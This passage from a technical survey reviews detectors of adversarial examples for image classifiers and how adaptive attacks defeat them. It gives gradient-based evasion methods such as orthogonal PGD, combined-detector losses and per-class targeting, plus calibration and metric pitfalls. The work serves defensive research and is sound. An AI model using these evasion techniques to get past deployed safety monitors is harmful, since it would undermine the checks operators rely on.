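Dropout still made the attack considerably harder. On CIFAR-10, the distortion rose about fivefold to 1.1, or roughly five levels per colour value if spread evenly, which people still can't see. It rose because the attacker doesn't know which units will be off and has to find one change that works on many slightly different networks. This is much the same task as fooling a hidden classifier by transfer. On MNIST, examples made for one such model also fooled another 90% of the time, or 98% with 15% more distortion. Carlini and Wagner call dropout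 the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken, and consider randomisation the most promising direction for future work. The defence needs a lot of computation, though, since each image takes 30 runs of the classifier.

### SafetyNet and gradients that lead nowhere

A detector can also defeat a gradient attack by not providing a useful gradient, which researchers call gradient masking. The adversarial examples remain, so an attacker who has another way of finding them still succeeds.

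Lu and colleagues designed SafetyNet on this principle: neither its rounded activations nor its support vector machine gives an attacker much of a gradient.

Lu and colleagues tested SafetyNet against attackers who knew about it. They replaced the rounding with a smooth curve and widened the kernel of the support vector machine, which gave the attack a gradient to follow. In SceneProof, their application for checking whether a photograph and its depth map are real, one detector on a late layer let 9.7% of unaltered fake pairs pass as real. The adaptive attack raised this to 16.3%. For a detector branch like Metzen's, the rate rose from 8.4% to 26.3%.

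SafetyNet looks much stronger on these figures, but the attack optimised against a smoothed copy of the detector, which Lu and colleagues acknowledge can be a poor approximation of the real one. They take the attack's failure as a sign of security, though it could equally have failed because the copy was inaccurate.

Comparing attackers helps to distinguish real robustness from masking. An attacker with full access can also use examples transferred from another network, so a white-box attack should do at least as well as a transfer attack. If it does worse, it is missing adversarial examples that exist. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) applies this check to classifiers that round their activations. A version that applied tanh before rounding kept 71.0% accuracy under a white-box attack but only 61.6% under transferred examples. With a different activation function, accuracy was lower under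 the white-box attack (48.9%) than under transferred examples (59.4%), as expected. The tanh version's apparent robustness was mostly masking.

SafetyNet's results also suggest that its white-box tests understate what an attacker could do, because the white-box attack did worse than transferred examples once the detector was in place. When the goal was to make real pairs look fake without being detected, the adaptive white-box attack succeeded on 3.7% of them, while examples transferred from a separately trained residual network succeeded on 27.2%. Against the unprotected classifier, the white-box attack did better, succeeding on 55.3% compared with 40.3% for the transferred examples. Lu and colleagues were more concerned about fakes that pass as real, where the best transferred examples did only slightly better than the white-box attack.

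In *Stochastic Substitute Training*, Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018) rebuilt SafetyNet on MNIST and found that a weak attack never got past it, while a better one succeeded on 98% of the digits they tried.

Feature squeezing compares the classifier's answers on the original image, a smoothed copy and a copy with pixel values rounded to fewer colour levels. The rounding leaves no useful gradient, so He and colleagues took gradients from the other two versions and checked the detector's full score on the images that the search produced. They found an adversarial example that escaped detection for every image in their samples. An attack can therefore succeed even when one part of the detector has no useful gradient.

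### Several weak detectors together

Even if each detector fails on its own, a combination might work, because the attacker has to evade all of them at once. He et al. tested this on CIFAR-10 with Gong's filter, Metzen's monitor and Feinman's density score. Their system flags an image if any of the three does, so it also raises the false alarms of all three.

To adapt the attack, He et al. only had to replace the detector's logit in $G$ with the highest of the three, $D(x) = \max_j D_j(x)$, which is negative only when all three detectors accept the image. The average distance rose by about 60%, from 0.11 without any detector to 0.18 with all three, but 0.18 still amounts to less than one level per colour value.

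He et al. suspected that the detectors shared weaknesses, so they made examples that fooled one detector and tried them on the others. The table shows the share that also fooled each detector.

| Examples made for | Gong's filter | Metzen's monitor | Feinman's density score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's filter | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's monitor | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman's density score | 21% | 18% | 100% |

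The density score added very little, since almost every example that fooled another detector also fooled it. Gong's filter and Metzen's monitor complemented each other somewhat better, but about half of the examples made to fool one also fooled the other without further work. Gong's filter takes pixels as input and Metzen's monitor takes hidden features, so the overlap shows that placing detectors in different parts of the system does not make their errors independent.

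The linear example suggests another reason why combinations help so little. Each additional detector rules out one more direction, and an attacker who loses three of 3,072 directions still has plenty left. A combination makes the attack much harder only if the forbidden directions together cover most of $w$.

The two kinds of squeezing in feature squeezing, arguably unlike these three detectors, were meant to work together, since each removes changes that the other misses. On MNIST, He and colleagues needed an average distance of 4.76 to defeat the combination, compared with 3.86 for the reduction in colour levels alone. On CIFAR-10, they needed a smaller distance for the combination (0.60) than for the reduction alone (0.95).

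Fooling the full detector should not be easier than fooling one of its parts, so the attack on the part probably didn't find the smallest changes. Measured distances are upper limits on the change an attacker needs. The adversarial CIFAR-10 images also received an average score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the clean originals, which means the classifier's answers were more consistent on the altered images.

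He and colleagues also attacked a scheme by Abbasi and Gagné that uses 21 classifiers for the ten MNIST digits. One classifier recognises every digit, and each of the others specialises in a subset chosen according to which digits attacks tend to confuse. Disagreement among the classifiers is meant to lower the system's confidence in an adversarial image. The attackers added up the losses of all the classifiers that could output the target digit and again succeeded on every image. On average, the adversarial images were only 6% further from the originals than those that fooled a single classifier with similar confidence.

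### The test that a defender has to run

Carlini and Wagner argue that anyone who proposes a detector should run these attacks on it. Their three levels of attacker knowledge suggest a sensible order for the tests. The first is a strong static attack. If the detector fails, further tests are unnecessary, and six of the ten schemes proved much weaker at this stage than researchers had believed. If it passes, the next test is an adaptive attack with full access. If that attack succeeds, it is worth testing with the weights hidden from the attacker to see how much protection secrecy would add.

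An adaptive attack has to target the score that the detector uses. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked four simple detectors this way on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10. Two of the detectors used hidden features, one used the classifier's highest probability, and one used a score computed from all its logits. They checked that every adversarial image was classified as its target class and stayed within the perturbation budget. Between 97% and 100% of these images got past the detectors, whose thresholds were set for a false-positive rate of about 5%.

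The attacks often went well past the threshold. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.55%, so almost every adversarial image scored as more normal than almost every clean one. Only the detector that Vashagh and Razavi-Far had trained against adaptive attacks did clearly better.

A percentage increase in distortion also needs a suitable baseline. Carlini and Wagner tested a defence by Bhagoji and colleagues that gives a simple fully connected classifier only the leading principal components of each digit. With 25 components, attacks needed changes nearly three times as large as with all 784 components. But attacks on an ordinary convolutional network with no defence needed even larger changes, and that network was more accurate on clean digits.

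A fair objection to the 2017 results is that Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten schemes, which had no public code. They found Metzen's monitor especially hard to train, so their version may have been weaker than the original. This could explain part of its poor result in the static test, but probably not the adaptive result, because Metzen and colleagues found much the same weakness in their own monitor.

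*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks later also defeated seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference and all thirteen in a study of defences published between 2018 and 2020.

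## Why a detector is hard to train

Adaptive attacks have defeated many detectors, most of which had trained only on static attacks. Adding adaptive attacks to the training helps, but the training examples still cover only some of the attacks that a detector may face. The optimiser can also fail to find a good detector even when one exists, and an attacker can respond to whatever the detector has learned.

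### "Adversarial" is not a fixed class

Adversarial images have only their effect on a classifier in common, unlike trucks, which look similar enough that a classifier trained on many of them can recognise new ones. The adversarial images in a training set also all come from particular attacks at particular settings, so a detector trained on them may not recognise those made in other ways.

Suppose that half of the training images are clean, with probability density $p_0$, and half come from attack $A$, with density $p_A$. The detector with the lowest possible cross-entropy outputs

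$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_A(x)}{p_A(x) + p_0(x)},$$

which is the probability that attack $A$ produced the image. Whether the image fools the classifier doesn't enter into it. A different attack may produce images that are very rare under both densities, and training then puts almost no constraint on the detector's output for them.

Gong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 filter on images altered with an attack budget of 0.03. It caught nearly every image altered at that budget or a larger one, but only 0.3% of those altered at 0.01. A filter that measures the strength of the gradient-sign pattern and puts its threshold halfway between 0 and 0.03 would behave this way, because 0.01 falls below the threshold. An attacker can get past such a filter by changing the image less, and small changes can still fool a classifier. A budget of 0.01 is about two and a half pixel levels out of 255, and Metzen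 and colleagues needed only one level to push a CIFAR-10 classifier below 30% accuracy.

Changing the attack algorithm had a similar effect. A filter trained on the fast gradient sign method was over 99% accurate on that attack but failed on JSMA, which changes a few pixels a lot. A filter trained on JSMA also failed on the gradient-sign images. A filter trained on both attacks was over 99% accurate on each. Gong and colleagues compare this to a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which does badly on the house numbers of SVHN, although a classifier trained on both datasets does well on both.

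A defender can therefore cover the known attacks by training on a mix of them, but attackers can keep devising new ones. Gong and colleagues also altered images by combining the gradient-sign direction with a random direction at right angles to it. Some of these images fooled a classifier adversarially trained on gradient-sign examples.

Metzen's results for ten ImageNet classes are less extreme but just as uneven. The table gives the accuracy of a monitor trained on one attack and tested on another, where guessing would score 50%.

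| Tested on | Trained on one-step | Trained on ten-step L-infinity | Trained on ten-step L2 | Trained on DeepFool L2 | Trained on DeepFool L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 89% | 88% | 63% | 84% | 89% |
| Ten-step L-infinity | 84% | 87% | 61% | 81% | 89% |
| Ten-step L2 | 66% | 74% | 90% | 88% | 87% |
| DeepFool L2 | 61% | 66% | 78% | 85% | 81% |
| DeepFool L-infinity | 80% | 83% | 69% | 83% | 91% |

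The monitor trained on the ten-step L2 attack scored 90% on that attack but only 61% on the L-infinity version, which uses nearly the same algorithm with a different distance measure. On CIFAR-10, monitors trained on one version had worked well on the other, so a defender has to repeat these measurements for each new classifier.

### The optimiser can miss a detector that exists

Metzen's failed ImageNet run is the clearest case. The monitor trained on the ten-step L2 attack with a budget of 400 did no better than chance. Spread evenly over the photograph, that budget would change each colour value by about one level. A monitor trained with a budget of 1,200 detected the faint changes made with a budget of 400 with 78% accuracy.

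Both runs used the same network design, so the failure can't be due to missing information in the hidden features or too small a network. Metzen and colleagues suspect that the optimiser got stuck in a poor local optimum or on a plateau, where the loss hardly changes in any direction.

A simplified case shows how a faint attack can produce such a plateau. Take a linear detector on features $\phi(x)$ and start with all its weights at zero, so that it gives every image a probability of one half. If $x'$ is the altered copy of $x$, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the weights is

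$$\nabla_w L = -\tfrac{1}{4}\left(\mathbb{E}[\phi(x')] - \mathbb{E}[\phi(x)]\right),$$

a quarter of the difference between the average altered image and the average clean one. If the attack makes changes a third as large, this difference also shrinks to roughly a third. The photographs in a training batch still vary as much as before, so the useful part of the gradient is harder to pick out from the noise. A larger budget gives the optimiser a clearer signal to start from.

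This seems to conflict with Gong's result, where a filter trained on large changes failed to detect small ones. A sensible compromise might be to start training with large changes and gradually reduce them, though Metzen and colleagues don't report trying this.

When Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the monitor, they also found its training "very difficult and highly sensitive", and they tried several optimisers, settings and starting weights. Their best version caught 99% of images from simple attacks such as the fast gradient sign method, but only 81% of those from their own attack, and with many false alarms. When a rebuilt detector does badly, it is hard to tell whether the design or the training run caused the problem, and a success may depend on settings that nobody else would find.

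### Training against an attacker who adapts

If a detector trains on a fixed set of images, an adaptive attacker can look for others that it accepts. Metzen and colleagues therefore generated new adversarial examples throughout training. In each small batch, they altered each image with probability one half, using the gradients of both the classifier and the current detector. They drew $\sigma$, the weight on fooling the detector, at random between 0 and 1, so the attacks varied in how strongly they targeted the detector. Because the detector kept changing, the same photograph was altered differently each time it was attacked.

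If $w$ stands for the detector's weights and $\delta_w(x)$ for the change that the attack finds against them, training tries to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[-\log\left(1-p_w(x)\right) - \log p_w\left(x+\delta_w(x)\right)\right],$$

where $p_w$ is the estimated probability that an image is adversarial. In ordinary training the data stay fixed while the weights change. Here every update to $w$ also changes $\delta_w$. The detector may learn to recognise one pattern, lose the ability when the attack switches to another, and then face the first pattern again. Metzen and colleagues recognised this risk of oscillation and unlearning, but found that training settled down without careful tuning.

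Hardening improved the monitor considerably. Against an attack with a budget of one level, the original monitor was close to chance at some values of $\sigma$, while the hardened one was over 70% accurate at all of them. However, 70% accuracy could still mean a false alarm on nearly one clean image in three.

Metzen and colleagues suggest that hardening the detector may leave fewer images that fool both the classifier and the detector, or may scatter those images so irregularly that an attack following gradients has trouble finding them. Only the first would give lasting protection, because the second is a form of gradient masking, which a better search could overcome. Their test can't distinguish between the two because it used the same kind of attack as the training.

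Carlini and Wagner trained their copy of the monitor on ready-made examples, "identically to Gong's defense", and reported no test of the hardened version. Their result doesn't show how much hardening would have helped.

### A separate detector for each class

Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, gave each class its own detector. The truck detector, for instance, has to tell real trucks from pictures of other things that someone has altered to pass as trucks. Detector $h_k$ for class $k$ learns by minimising

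$$\mathbb{E}_{x \notin k}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\left(h_k(x+\delta), 0\right)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \in k}\left[L\left(h_k(x), 1\right)\right],$$

where 1 stands for a real member of the class and 0 for an impostor, the reverse of Metzen's labels. The training is asymmetrical because the attack alters only the images from other classes.

This objective does not include the classifier. A real attacker also has to make the classifier output $k$. Without that condition, the training attack has more freedom, so its maximum loss is at least as high as any a real attacker could cause. It also no longer has to balance two goals. This bound would be the performance guarantee that Yin and colleagues describe if the inner maximum were exact, but PGD only approximates it.

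How well PGD approximates the worst-case perturbation depends a lot on its step size. Yin and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 detectors at a perturbation budget of two pixel levels, one with ten steps of half a level and the other with ten steps of a whole level. When they tested both with ten half-level steps, the detector trained on larger steps had the higher AUROC, 99.7% against 98.7%. When they tested with forty steps of a tenth of a level, its AUROC dropped to 88.5%, while the other detector's was 98.9%. During training, the larger-step detector's AUROC on altered training images reached 100% in under a hundred iterations, while its performance on clean test images fell. They think the large steps produced images resembling noise, which a detector can separate from photographs without learning anything useful.

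Training was also harder with a larger perturbation budget. With a budget of two pixel levels, it took a few thousand iterations and didn't reduce the AUROC on clean images. With the usual eight, it hadn't converged after 20,000 iterations, and the AUROC on clean images fell from 99.7% to 99.1%. Under attack, the finished detectors' AUROC ranged from 78.9% for cats to 95.5% for automobiles. Raising the number of attack steps from 40 to 500 lowered the AUROC of the two detectors tested by about half a point at most.

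Yin and colleagues combined the detectors in two ways. In the integrated system, an ordinary classifier picks a label and the detector for that label accepts or rejects the image. The generative system has no separate classifier and picks the label whose detector gives the highest score. On CIFAR-10, an attacker had to change an image by an average L2 distance of 1.5 to defeat the generative system, compared with 1.1 for Feinman's dropout test, the previous best. Yin and colleagues warn that these distances are imprecise. They also used results on the test images to choose which version of the CIFAR-10 detectors to keep. The generative system runs about ten times slower than a single classifier.

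### A better attack on the same detectors

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, initially expected these detectors to withstand attack. The design was simple and showed no sign of gradient masking. They found that the attack Yin and colleagues had used for testing was weak.

Suppose that the attack has already made the classifier label a dog as a truck. Only the truck detector will now check the image, but the attack went on raising whichever wrong-class detector scored highest, which might be the one for ships. This used up part of the budget without bringing the image any closer to acceptance. Tramèr and colleagues fixed a target class $t$ instead. Their attack first raises the margin

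$$Z(x')_t - \max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i$$

until it passes a small constant, and from then on raises only $h_t(x')$. They ran 100 steps for each of the nine wrong classes and kept the best result. For the generative system, the detectors' own scores take the place of the logits.

The table gives the robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a false-positive rate of 5%.

| System | Original attack | Attack on each class in turn |
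|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 30% | 11% |
| Generative | 55% | 37% |

The ten detectors' 37% is lower than a single classifier achieves with ordinary adversarial training. Still, the detectors gained some robustness. Doubling the number of attack steps and adding ten random restarts lowered the figures by only one more point.

Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the attack used in training was imperfect. Training teaches the truck detector to give altered images of dogs a low score, but it doesn't teach the dog detector to keep giving them a high one. They suggest training all the detectors on altered images.

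They found a similar problem in ME-Net, a defence that deletes random pixels from an image, reconstructs it and then classifies it. An adversarially trained version kept 32% accuracy under their attack, while the same kind of network kept over 40% with adversarial training alone. The attack used in ME-Net's training hadn't averaged over the random deletions, so it was probably too weak to find the worst images. Adversarial training protects only against what the training attack can find, and adding a defence can make that attack less effective.

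### RADAR

In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) returned to a single filter and trained it against a stronger adaptive attack. Their method, RADAR, is close to Metzen and colleagues' 2017 method, except that the detector is a full-sized image network that takes pixels as input. They first trained it on ordinary PGD examples, then fine-tuned it for 20 passes over the data, using batches split equally between clean images and new adaptive examples.

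The attack deals with a conflict between its two goals. A change that fools the classifier may make the image more suspicious to the detector, and simply adding the gradients can leave the attack stuck between the two. Orthogonal PGD, an attack by Bryniarski and colleagues, works on one goal at a time. If $g_c$ and $g_d$ are the gradients of the classifier's and the detector's losses, it removes from $g_c$ the part that lies along $g_d$:

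$$g = g_c - \frac{g_c \cdot g_d}{\|g_d\|^2}\, g_d.$$

A small step along $g$ pushes the classifier towards a mistake while leaving the detector's loss almost unchanged. Once the classifier is wrong, the attack steps towards fooling the detector while leaving the classifier's loss almost unchanged. A simpler version, selective PGD, follows the gradient of whichever network the image hasn't fooled yet.

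Lapid and colleagues trained six filters on each of three datasets, including a 50-class subset of ImageNet. Before the fine-tuning, every filter detected ordinary PGD examples perfectly. The table shows the averages under orthogonal PGD, where an attack succeeds if it fools both networks at a false-positive rate of 5%.

| Dataset | AUROC before | AUROC after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
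|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13% | 98% | 84% | 1% |
| SVHN | 0% | 99% | 98% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 0% | 99% | 98% | 0% |

Selective PGD gave almost the same results, succeeding at most 6% of the time against any fine-tuned filter. The filters also worked when the attack targeted a classifier they hadn't trained with.

These results are far better than Yin's, but there are good reasons to doubt them. The budget was 16/255, twice the usual size, and larger changes are easier to detect. At smaller budgets, orthogonal PGD's success rate rose to as much as 17% on some filters. Lapid and colleagues still report 99.8% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 89.8% for the best of four earlier defences.

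The step size is more worrying. It was 0.03, or nearly eight levels, about half the budget. Yin and colleagues used the same proportion and got a detector that looked excellent until they attacked it with smaller steps. RADAR's attack took 100 steps instead of ten, which may partly compensate, but the tests of the finished filters vary the budget and not the attacker's step size.

Lapid and colleagues also plot the attacker's loss during the search. Before fine-tuning, it fell to nearly zero within a few steps. Afterwards, it levelled off orders of magnitude higher. They take this as a sign of robustness, but it could equally be a sign of gradient masking. The detector was fine-tuned against Orthogonal PGD, and selective PGD is closely related, so success against both is weak evidence against masking. Examples transferred from a separately trained filter, or an attack that uses no gradients,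 would be a better test.

Someone repeating the work would also have to search for good settings. Lapid and colleagues found that the learning rate, the batch size and the number of attack steps all affected the result. They report that learning rates of 0.1 and 0.01 did worse than smaller ones, yet they name 0.01 as their choice.

### A second classifier as verifier

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far avoid teaching a network the label "adversarial" at all. They keep the classifier $f$ fixed and train a second classifier, the verifier $g$, to give altered images their original labels. If the classifier answers $\hat y$, the detector's score is

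$$A(x) = 1 - \pi_g(\hat y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_g(\hat y \mid x)$ is the probability that the verifier assigns to that answer. The system rejects the image if the score is too high. It sets a separate threshold for each predicted class so that about 5% of clean images set off the alarm.

The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier. For each training image $x$ with correct label $y$, the method picks a wrong target label $r$ and searches within 8/255 for an image $u$ that minimises

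$$\ell\left(f(u), r\right) - \ell\left(g(u), y\right) + 0.05\, G(u, r).$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy. The first term pushes the classifier towards $r$, and the second pushes the verifier away from the correct label. The last term makes the classifier's hidden features for the altered image resemble those of a real member of class $r$. To compute it, Vashagh and Razavi-Far select up to 256 hidden features per class that best separate real members from images altered to pass as members. They call the typical values of these features the class's signature. $G$ is large when the features of $u$ are unusually far from the signature of $r$, or not clearly closer to it than to the other signatures.

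The search takes seven steps and returns an altered image $\tilde x$. The verifier then minimises

$$\ell\left(g(x), y\right) + 1.5\,\ell\left(g(\tilde x), y\right) + 0.5\, D_{KL}\left(\pi_f(x) \,\|\, \pi_g(x)\right).$$

The first two terms reward correct labels on the clean and the altered image. The third, called distillation, penalises the verifier for departing from the classifier's probabilities on clean images. After training, the system no longer needs the signatures and runs each network once per image.

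Apart from the signatures and the distillation, this is adversarial training of a second classifier. As usual with such training, accuracy on clean images is lower, at 85.7% on CIFAR-10 for the verifier compared with 93.4% for the original classifier. The operator doesn't use the verifier's labels, though, so the lower accuracy matters only if it leads to more false alarms or forces a looser threshold.

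The training attack has a flaw similar to the one that Tramèr and colleagues found in Yin's test. To evade the detector, an attacker needs the verifier to assign a high probability to $r$. The training attack is only designed to lower the verifier's probability for $y$, which it can also do by raising the probability of a third class. Training against an attack that directly raised the probability of $r$ might produce a stronger verifier.

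Vashagh and Razavi-Far then attacked the finished system with several methods. One was APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Another starts from examples made by AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, and refines them against the detector. The table gives the bypass rate among images that had already fooled the classifier into giving the target label.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
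|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| APGD, L-infinity | 57.5% | 56.8% | 51.2% |
| AutoAttack, then refined, L-infinity | 57.1% | 56.0% | 51.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner's method, L2 | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

More than half of the successful attacks got past the verifier, but the four simple detectors attacked for comparison stopped almost none. None of those detectors had been trained against adaptive attacks, so the comparison is better evidence about that kind of training than about this verifier. A hardened monitor like Metzen's or a filter like RADAR would have been a stronger baseline.

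Vashagh and Razavi-Far's ablations, which removed one part of the method at a time, support the same conclusion. Without adaptive training, the bypass rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 53.8% to 99.8%. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier, so without this training an image that fools one will usually fool the other. Removing distillation hardly changed detection but made the verifier less accurate on clean images.

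The signatures made detection worse. Without them, the bypass rate under PGD fell from 57.2% to 51.1% on CIFAR-10, and the AUROC rose from 79.1% to 83.2%. They improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images, but the thresholds hold the false-positive rate near 5% with or without them. The version without signatures therefore looks like the better detector.

The similar results for the three L-infinity attacks are encouraging but don't show much generalisation, because all three follow gradients within the same budget and the refined attack finishes with PGD. Each attack also aimed at an assigned class. An attacker who would accept any wrong label could try all nine, as Tramèr and colleagues did, and would probably get past the verifier more often.

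The L2 attack uses a different distance measure, and on CIFAR-10 and SVHN nearly all of its examples got past the verifier, partly because it allowed larger changes. Its limit was an L2 distance of 3.0, while changing every pixel value in a 32 by 32 image by the full L-infinity budget gives an L2 distance of only 1.74. On STL-10, whose original images are 96 by 96 pixels, the same calculation gives about 5.2. The L2 limit was therefore tighter than the L-infinity limit on STL-10, which probably explains why the verifier did better against the L2 attack there than against the L-infinity attacks.

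## Setting the threshold and reporting results

An operator normally sets a detector's threshold using clean data alone, because nobody knows in advance what the attacks will look like.

### From a score to a threshold

The operator sets aside clean inputs that played no part in training, scores them, and chooses a tolerable false-positive rate, $\alpha$. The threshold is the score that a share $\alpha$ of these inputs exceeds:

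$$\tau = \mathrm{Quantile}_{1-\alpha}\left(s(x_1), \dots, s(x_n)\right).$$

With 10,000 clean images and a false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold sits just below the 100 highest scores. The acceptable rate depends on what happens after an alarm. A team that can check 100 false alarms in every 100,000 inputs needs a rate of about 0.1%.

A small sample makes the threshold unreliable. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes SAEgis, a monitor for models that answer questions about images. SAEgis re-expresses the model's hidden features using 32,768 units, few of which are active at once, and counts how many of 256 attack-related units switch on. The threshold is the 98th percentile of the counts for 100 clean images. Wang and colleagues write that this keeps false alarms to at most 2%, but only two of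 the images lie above the threshold. About one in eight samples of 100 clean images will give a threshold with a true false-positive rate above 5%.

Wan and Yang (2026), in *VoteAlign*, allow for this uncertainty with the Neyman–Pearson rule. They sort the $n$ clean scores from lowest to highest and use the score at the smallest rank $k$ for which

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}(1-\alpha)^i\alpha^{n-i} \le \delta.$$

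The sum limits to $\delta$ the chance that an unlucky sample gives a threshold so low that the true rate exceeds $\alpha$. Wan and Yang chose 0.1% for $\alpha$, 5% for $\delta$, and 50,000 clean images. An ordinary quantile would leave 50 of those images above the threshold, while this rule leaves about 38. With these values of $\alpha$ and $\delta$, the rule needs at least 2,995 images to give a threshold. When Wan and Yang drew different samples of 3,000, their detector's false-positive rate ranged from 0.007% to 0.036%. With samples of 20,000, it stayed between 0.024% and 0.031%.

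A single threshold can also produce more false alarms for some classes than for others. If clean pictures of cats tend to score higher than clean pictures of trucks, most of the false alarms will be cats. Vashagh and Razavi-Far therefore set a separate threshold for each predicted class, at the 95th percentile of scores on 15% of the training data. Classes with fewer than 20 calibration images use a common threshold instead. On CIFAR-10, the class thresholds caught 42.8% of adversarial images at a false-positive rate of 5.55%, compared with 38.8% at an overall false-positive rate of exactly 5%. Part of the gain comes from the slightly higher false-positive rate.

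Splitting the data by class leaves fewer images for each threshold. CIFAR-10 provides about 750 per class, but STL-10 has 5,000 labelled training images, which leaves about 75 per class, and roughly four of those determine each threshold. An attacker who doesn't care which wrong label the classifier gives can also aim for the class with the loosest threshold.

No calibration rule can guarantee the intended false-positive rate if the clean inputs change after the operator sets the threshold. Wan and Yang tested a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, with a threshold set on ImageNet for a false-positive rate of 0.5%. It flagged 57% of clean satellite photographs. Resetting the threshold on satellite photographs reduced this to 0.2%, but the detection rate fell from 84% to 29%. SAEgis also produced more false positives than intended when moved from everyday pictures to medical ones.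 In one test, a single-layer version flagged about 41% of clean images instead of the intended 2%.

### Why accuracy and AUROC mislead

Carlini and Wagner point out that a detector with 60% accuracy can be very useful or entirely useless. Suppose half the test images are adversarial. A detector that catches 20% of them with no false alarms is 60% accurate, and so is one that catches all of them but flags 80% of clean images. An operator could use the first detector, but the second would reject most ordinary traffic. Accuracy is even less informative when attacks are rare. If one input in 1,000 is adversarial, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate.

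AUROC doesn't depend on the share of attacks, but it averages the true-positive rate over every possible false-positive rate $f$:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \int_0^1 \mathrm{TPR}(f)\,df.$$

AUROC averages the detection rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, so rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of the range. A detector that catches no adversarial examples until it flags 1% of clean images, and catches all adversarial examples from that point on, has an AUROC of 99%.

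Real detectors show the same problem in milder form. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier had an AUROC of 71.5% against the L2 attack on SVHN, well above the 50% expected from guessing. At a 5% false-positive rate, however, it detected only 2.4% of the adversarial images, less than the 5% that flagging images at random would detect. NeuroTrace, the monitor that records a graph of the classifier's computation, had an AUROC of 99.68% against one attack but missed 11% of the adversarial images at a 1% false-positive rate.

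Even the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate, the better measure, needs checking. For two malware attacks, Ben Hmida and Khan report an AUROC of 100% but a true-positive rate of 0% at 1% false positives. An AUROC of 100% means the detector separates the two groups perfectly, so it would catch every adversarial example at that false-positive rate, and the zeros must come from the calculation. They warn that these entries are unreliable.

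### Rare attacks and false alarms

If a share $\pi$ of all inputs is adversarial, and the detector has true-positive rate $t$ and false-positive rate $f$, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Carlini and Wagner's reimplementation of Metzen's monitor caught 81% of adversarial images and flagged 28% of clean ones. If 100 of 100,000 inputs were attacks, a monitor with those rates would catch 81 attacks and raise 27,972 false alarms among the 99,900 clean inputs, so only about 0.3% of its alarms would be real.

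Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier, set to a 1% false-positive rate, caught 21.5% of adversarial images on CIFAR-10. At those rates, if 100 of 100,000 inputs were attacks, it would catch 21 or 22 of them and raise 999 false alarms. A team reviewing the alarms would check nearly 50 for each attack it found, and almost four-fifths of the attacks would get through.

Even a detector that catches every attack needs a false-positive rate about as low as the share of inputs that are attacks, here 0.1%, for half of its alarms to be real. A false-positive rate of 1% is a convenient standard for comparing detectors, but it may therefore be far too high for a system that faces few attacks.

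Precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, depends on how common attacks are in the test. Half of the images in Wang and colleagues' tests were adversarial, and precision was often around 98%. If only one input in 1,000 were an attack, a detector that caught 99% of attacks and flagged 2% of clean images would have a precision of about 5%.

### A detector built for few false alarms

Wan and Yang designed VoteAlign for this low range. It monitors CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by comparing them with written class names. VoteAlign reads the features after the fourth, eighth and twelfth blocks of CLIP's image network and passes them to three small scoring models, or heads, which Wan and Yang trained on 8,000 pairs of clean and PGD-altered images.

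Two of the heads also learn from the clean images that are hardest to tell from attacks. After each pass over the data, Wan and Yang select the 1% of clean images with the highest scores. For each such image $z$ and adversarial image $x'$, they add the loss

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,1 + s(z) - s(x')}\right),$$

which is large unless the adversarial image scores well above the clean one. This concentrates training on the few clean images that determine a strict threshold.

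VoteAlign puts the three scores on a common scale and averages them. If the average exceeds the threshold, a linear support vector machine checks the same features, and the system raises an alarm only if both tests flag the input. The second test can remove a false alarm without raising the threshold, which would miss attacks with lower scores. It never adds an alarm, so the false-positive limit set during calibration still holds. In ten repeated training runs, the second test removed 62% of the false alarms, while the average number of missed attacks rose from 1.6 to 1.8 out of 3,066.

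On ImageNet, VoteAlign caught 99.97% of successful 40-step PGD attacks and flagged 27 of 100,000 clean images. The best of seven other detectors, TTP, caught 95.56% and flagged 89 clean images. If one in 1,000 inputs were an attack, about 79% of VoteAlign's alarms would be real, compared with 52% of TTP's. VoteAlign also caught at least 99.48% of adversarial images from each of four other attacks, including AutoAttack.

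The comparison favours VoteAlign, because only one of the other detectors had trained on PGD examples, and that one used just 256 pairs. All five attacks also had the same L-infinity budget of 3/255, and most are closely related to PGD.

A more serious limitation is that every attack targeted only the classifier. Gong's filter also had near-perfect results against such attacks. An attacker who knows about VoteAlign can compute gradients through all its parts and needs to get past only one of its two tests. The support vector machine may be the easier target, since it applies a fixed linear rule to features of a public model. Wan and Yang's results are good evidence that the detector raises few false alarms, but they don't show how well it would stop an adaptive attacker.

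### Testing a group of inputs

A system can also collect inputs and test whether the group as a whole looks clean. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares each group with a reference set of clean images by calculating two statistics on features from just before the classifier's last layer.

One measures how widely the features are spread. For a set $Z$ of $m$ images with features $\phi(z_i)$, the spread is

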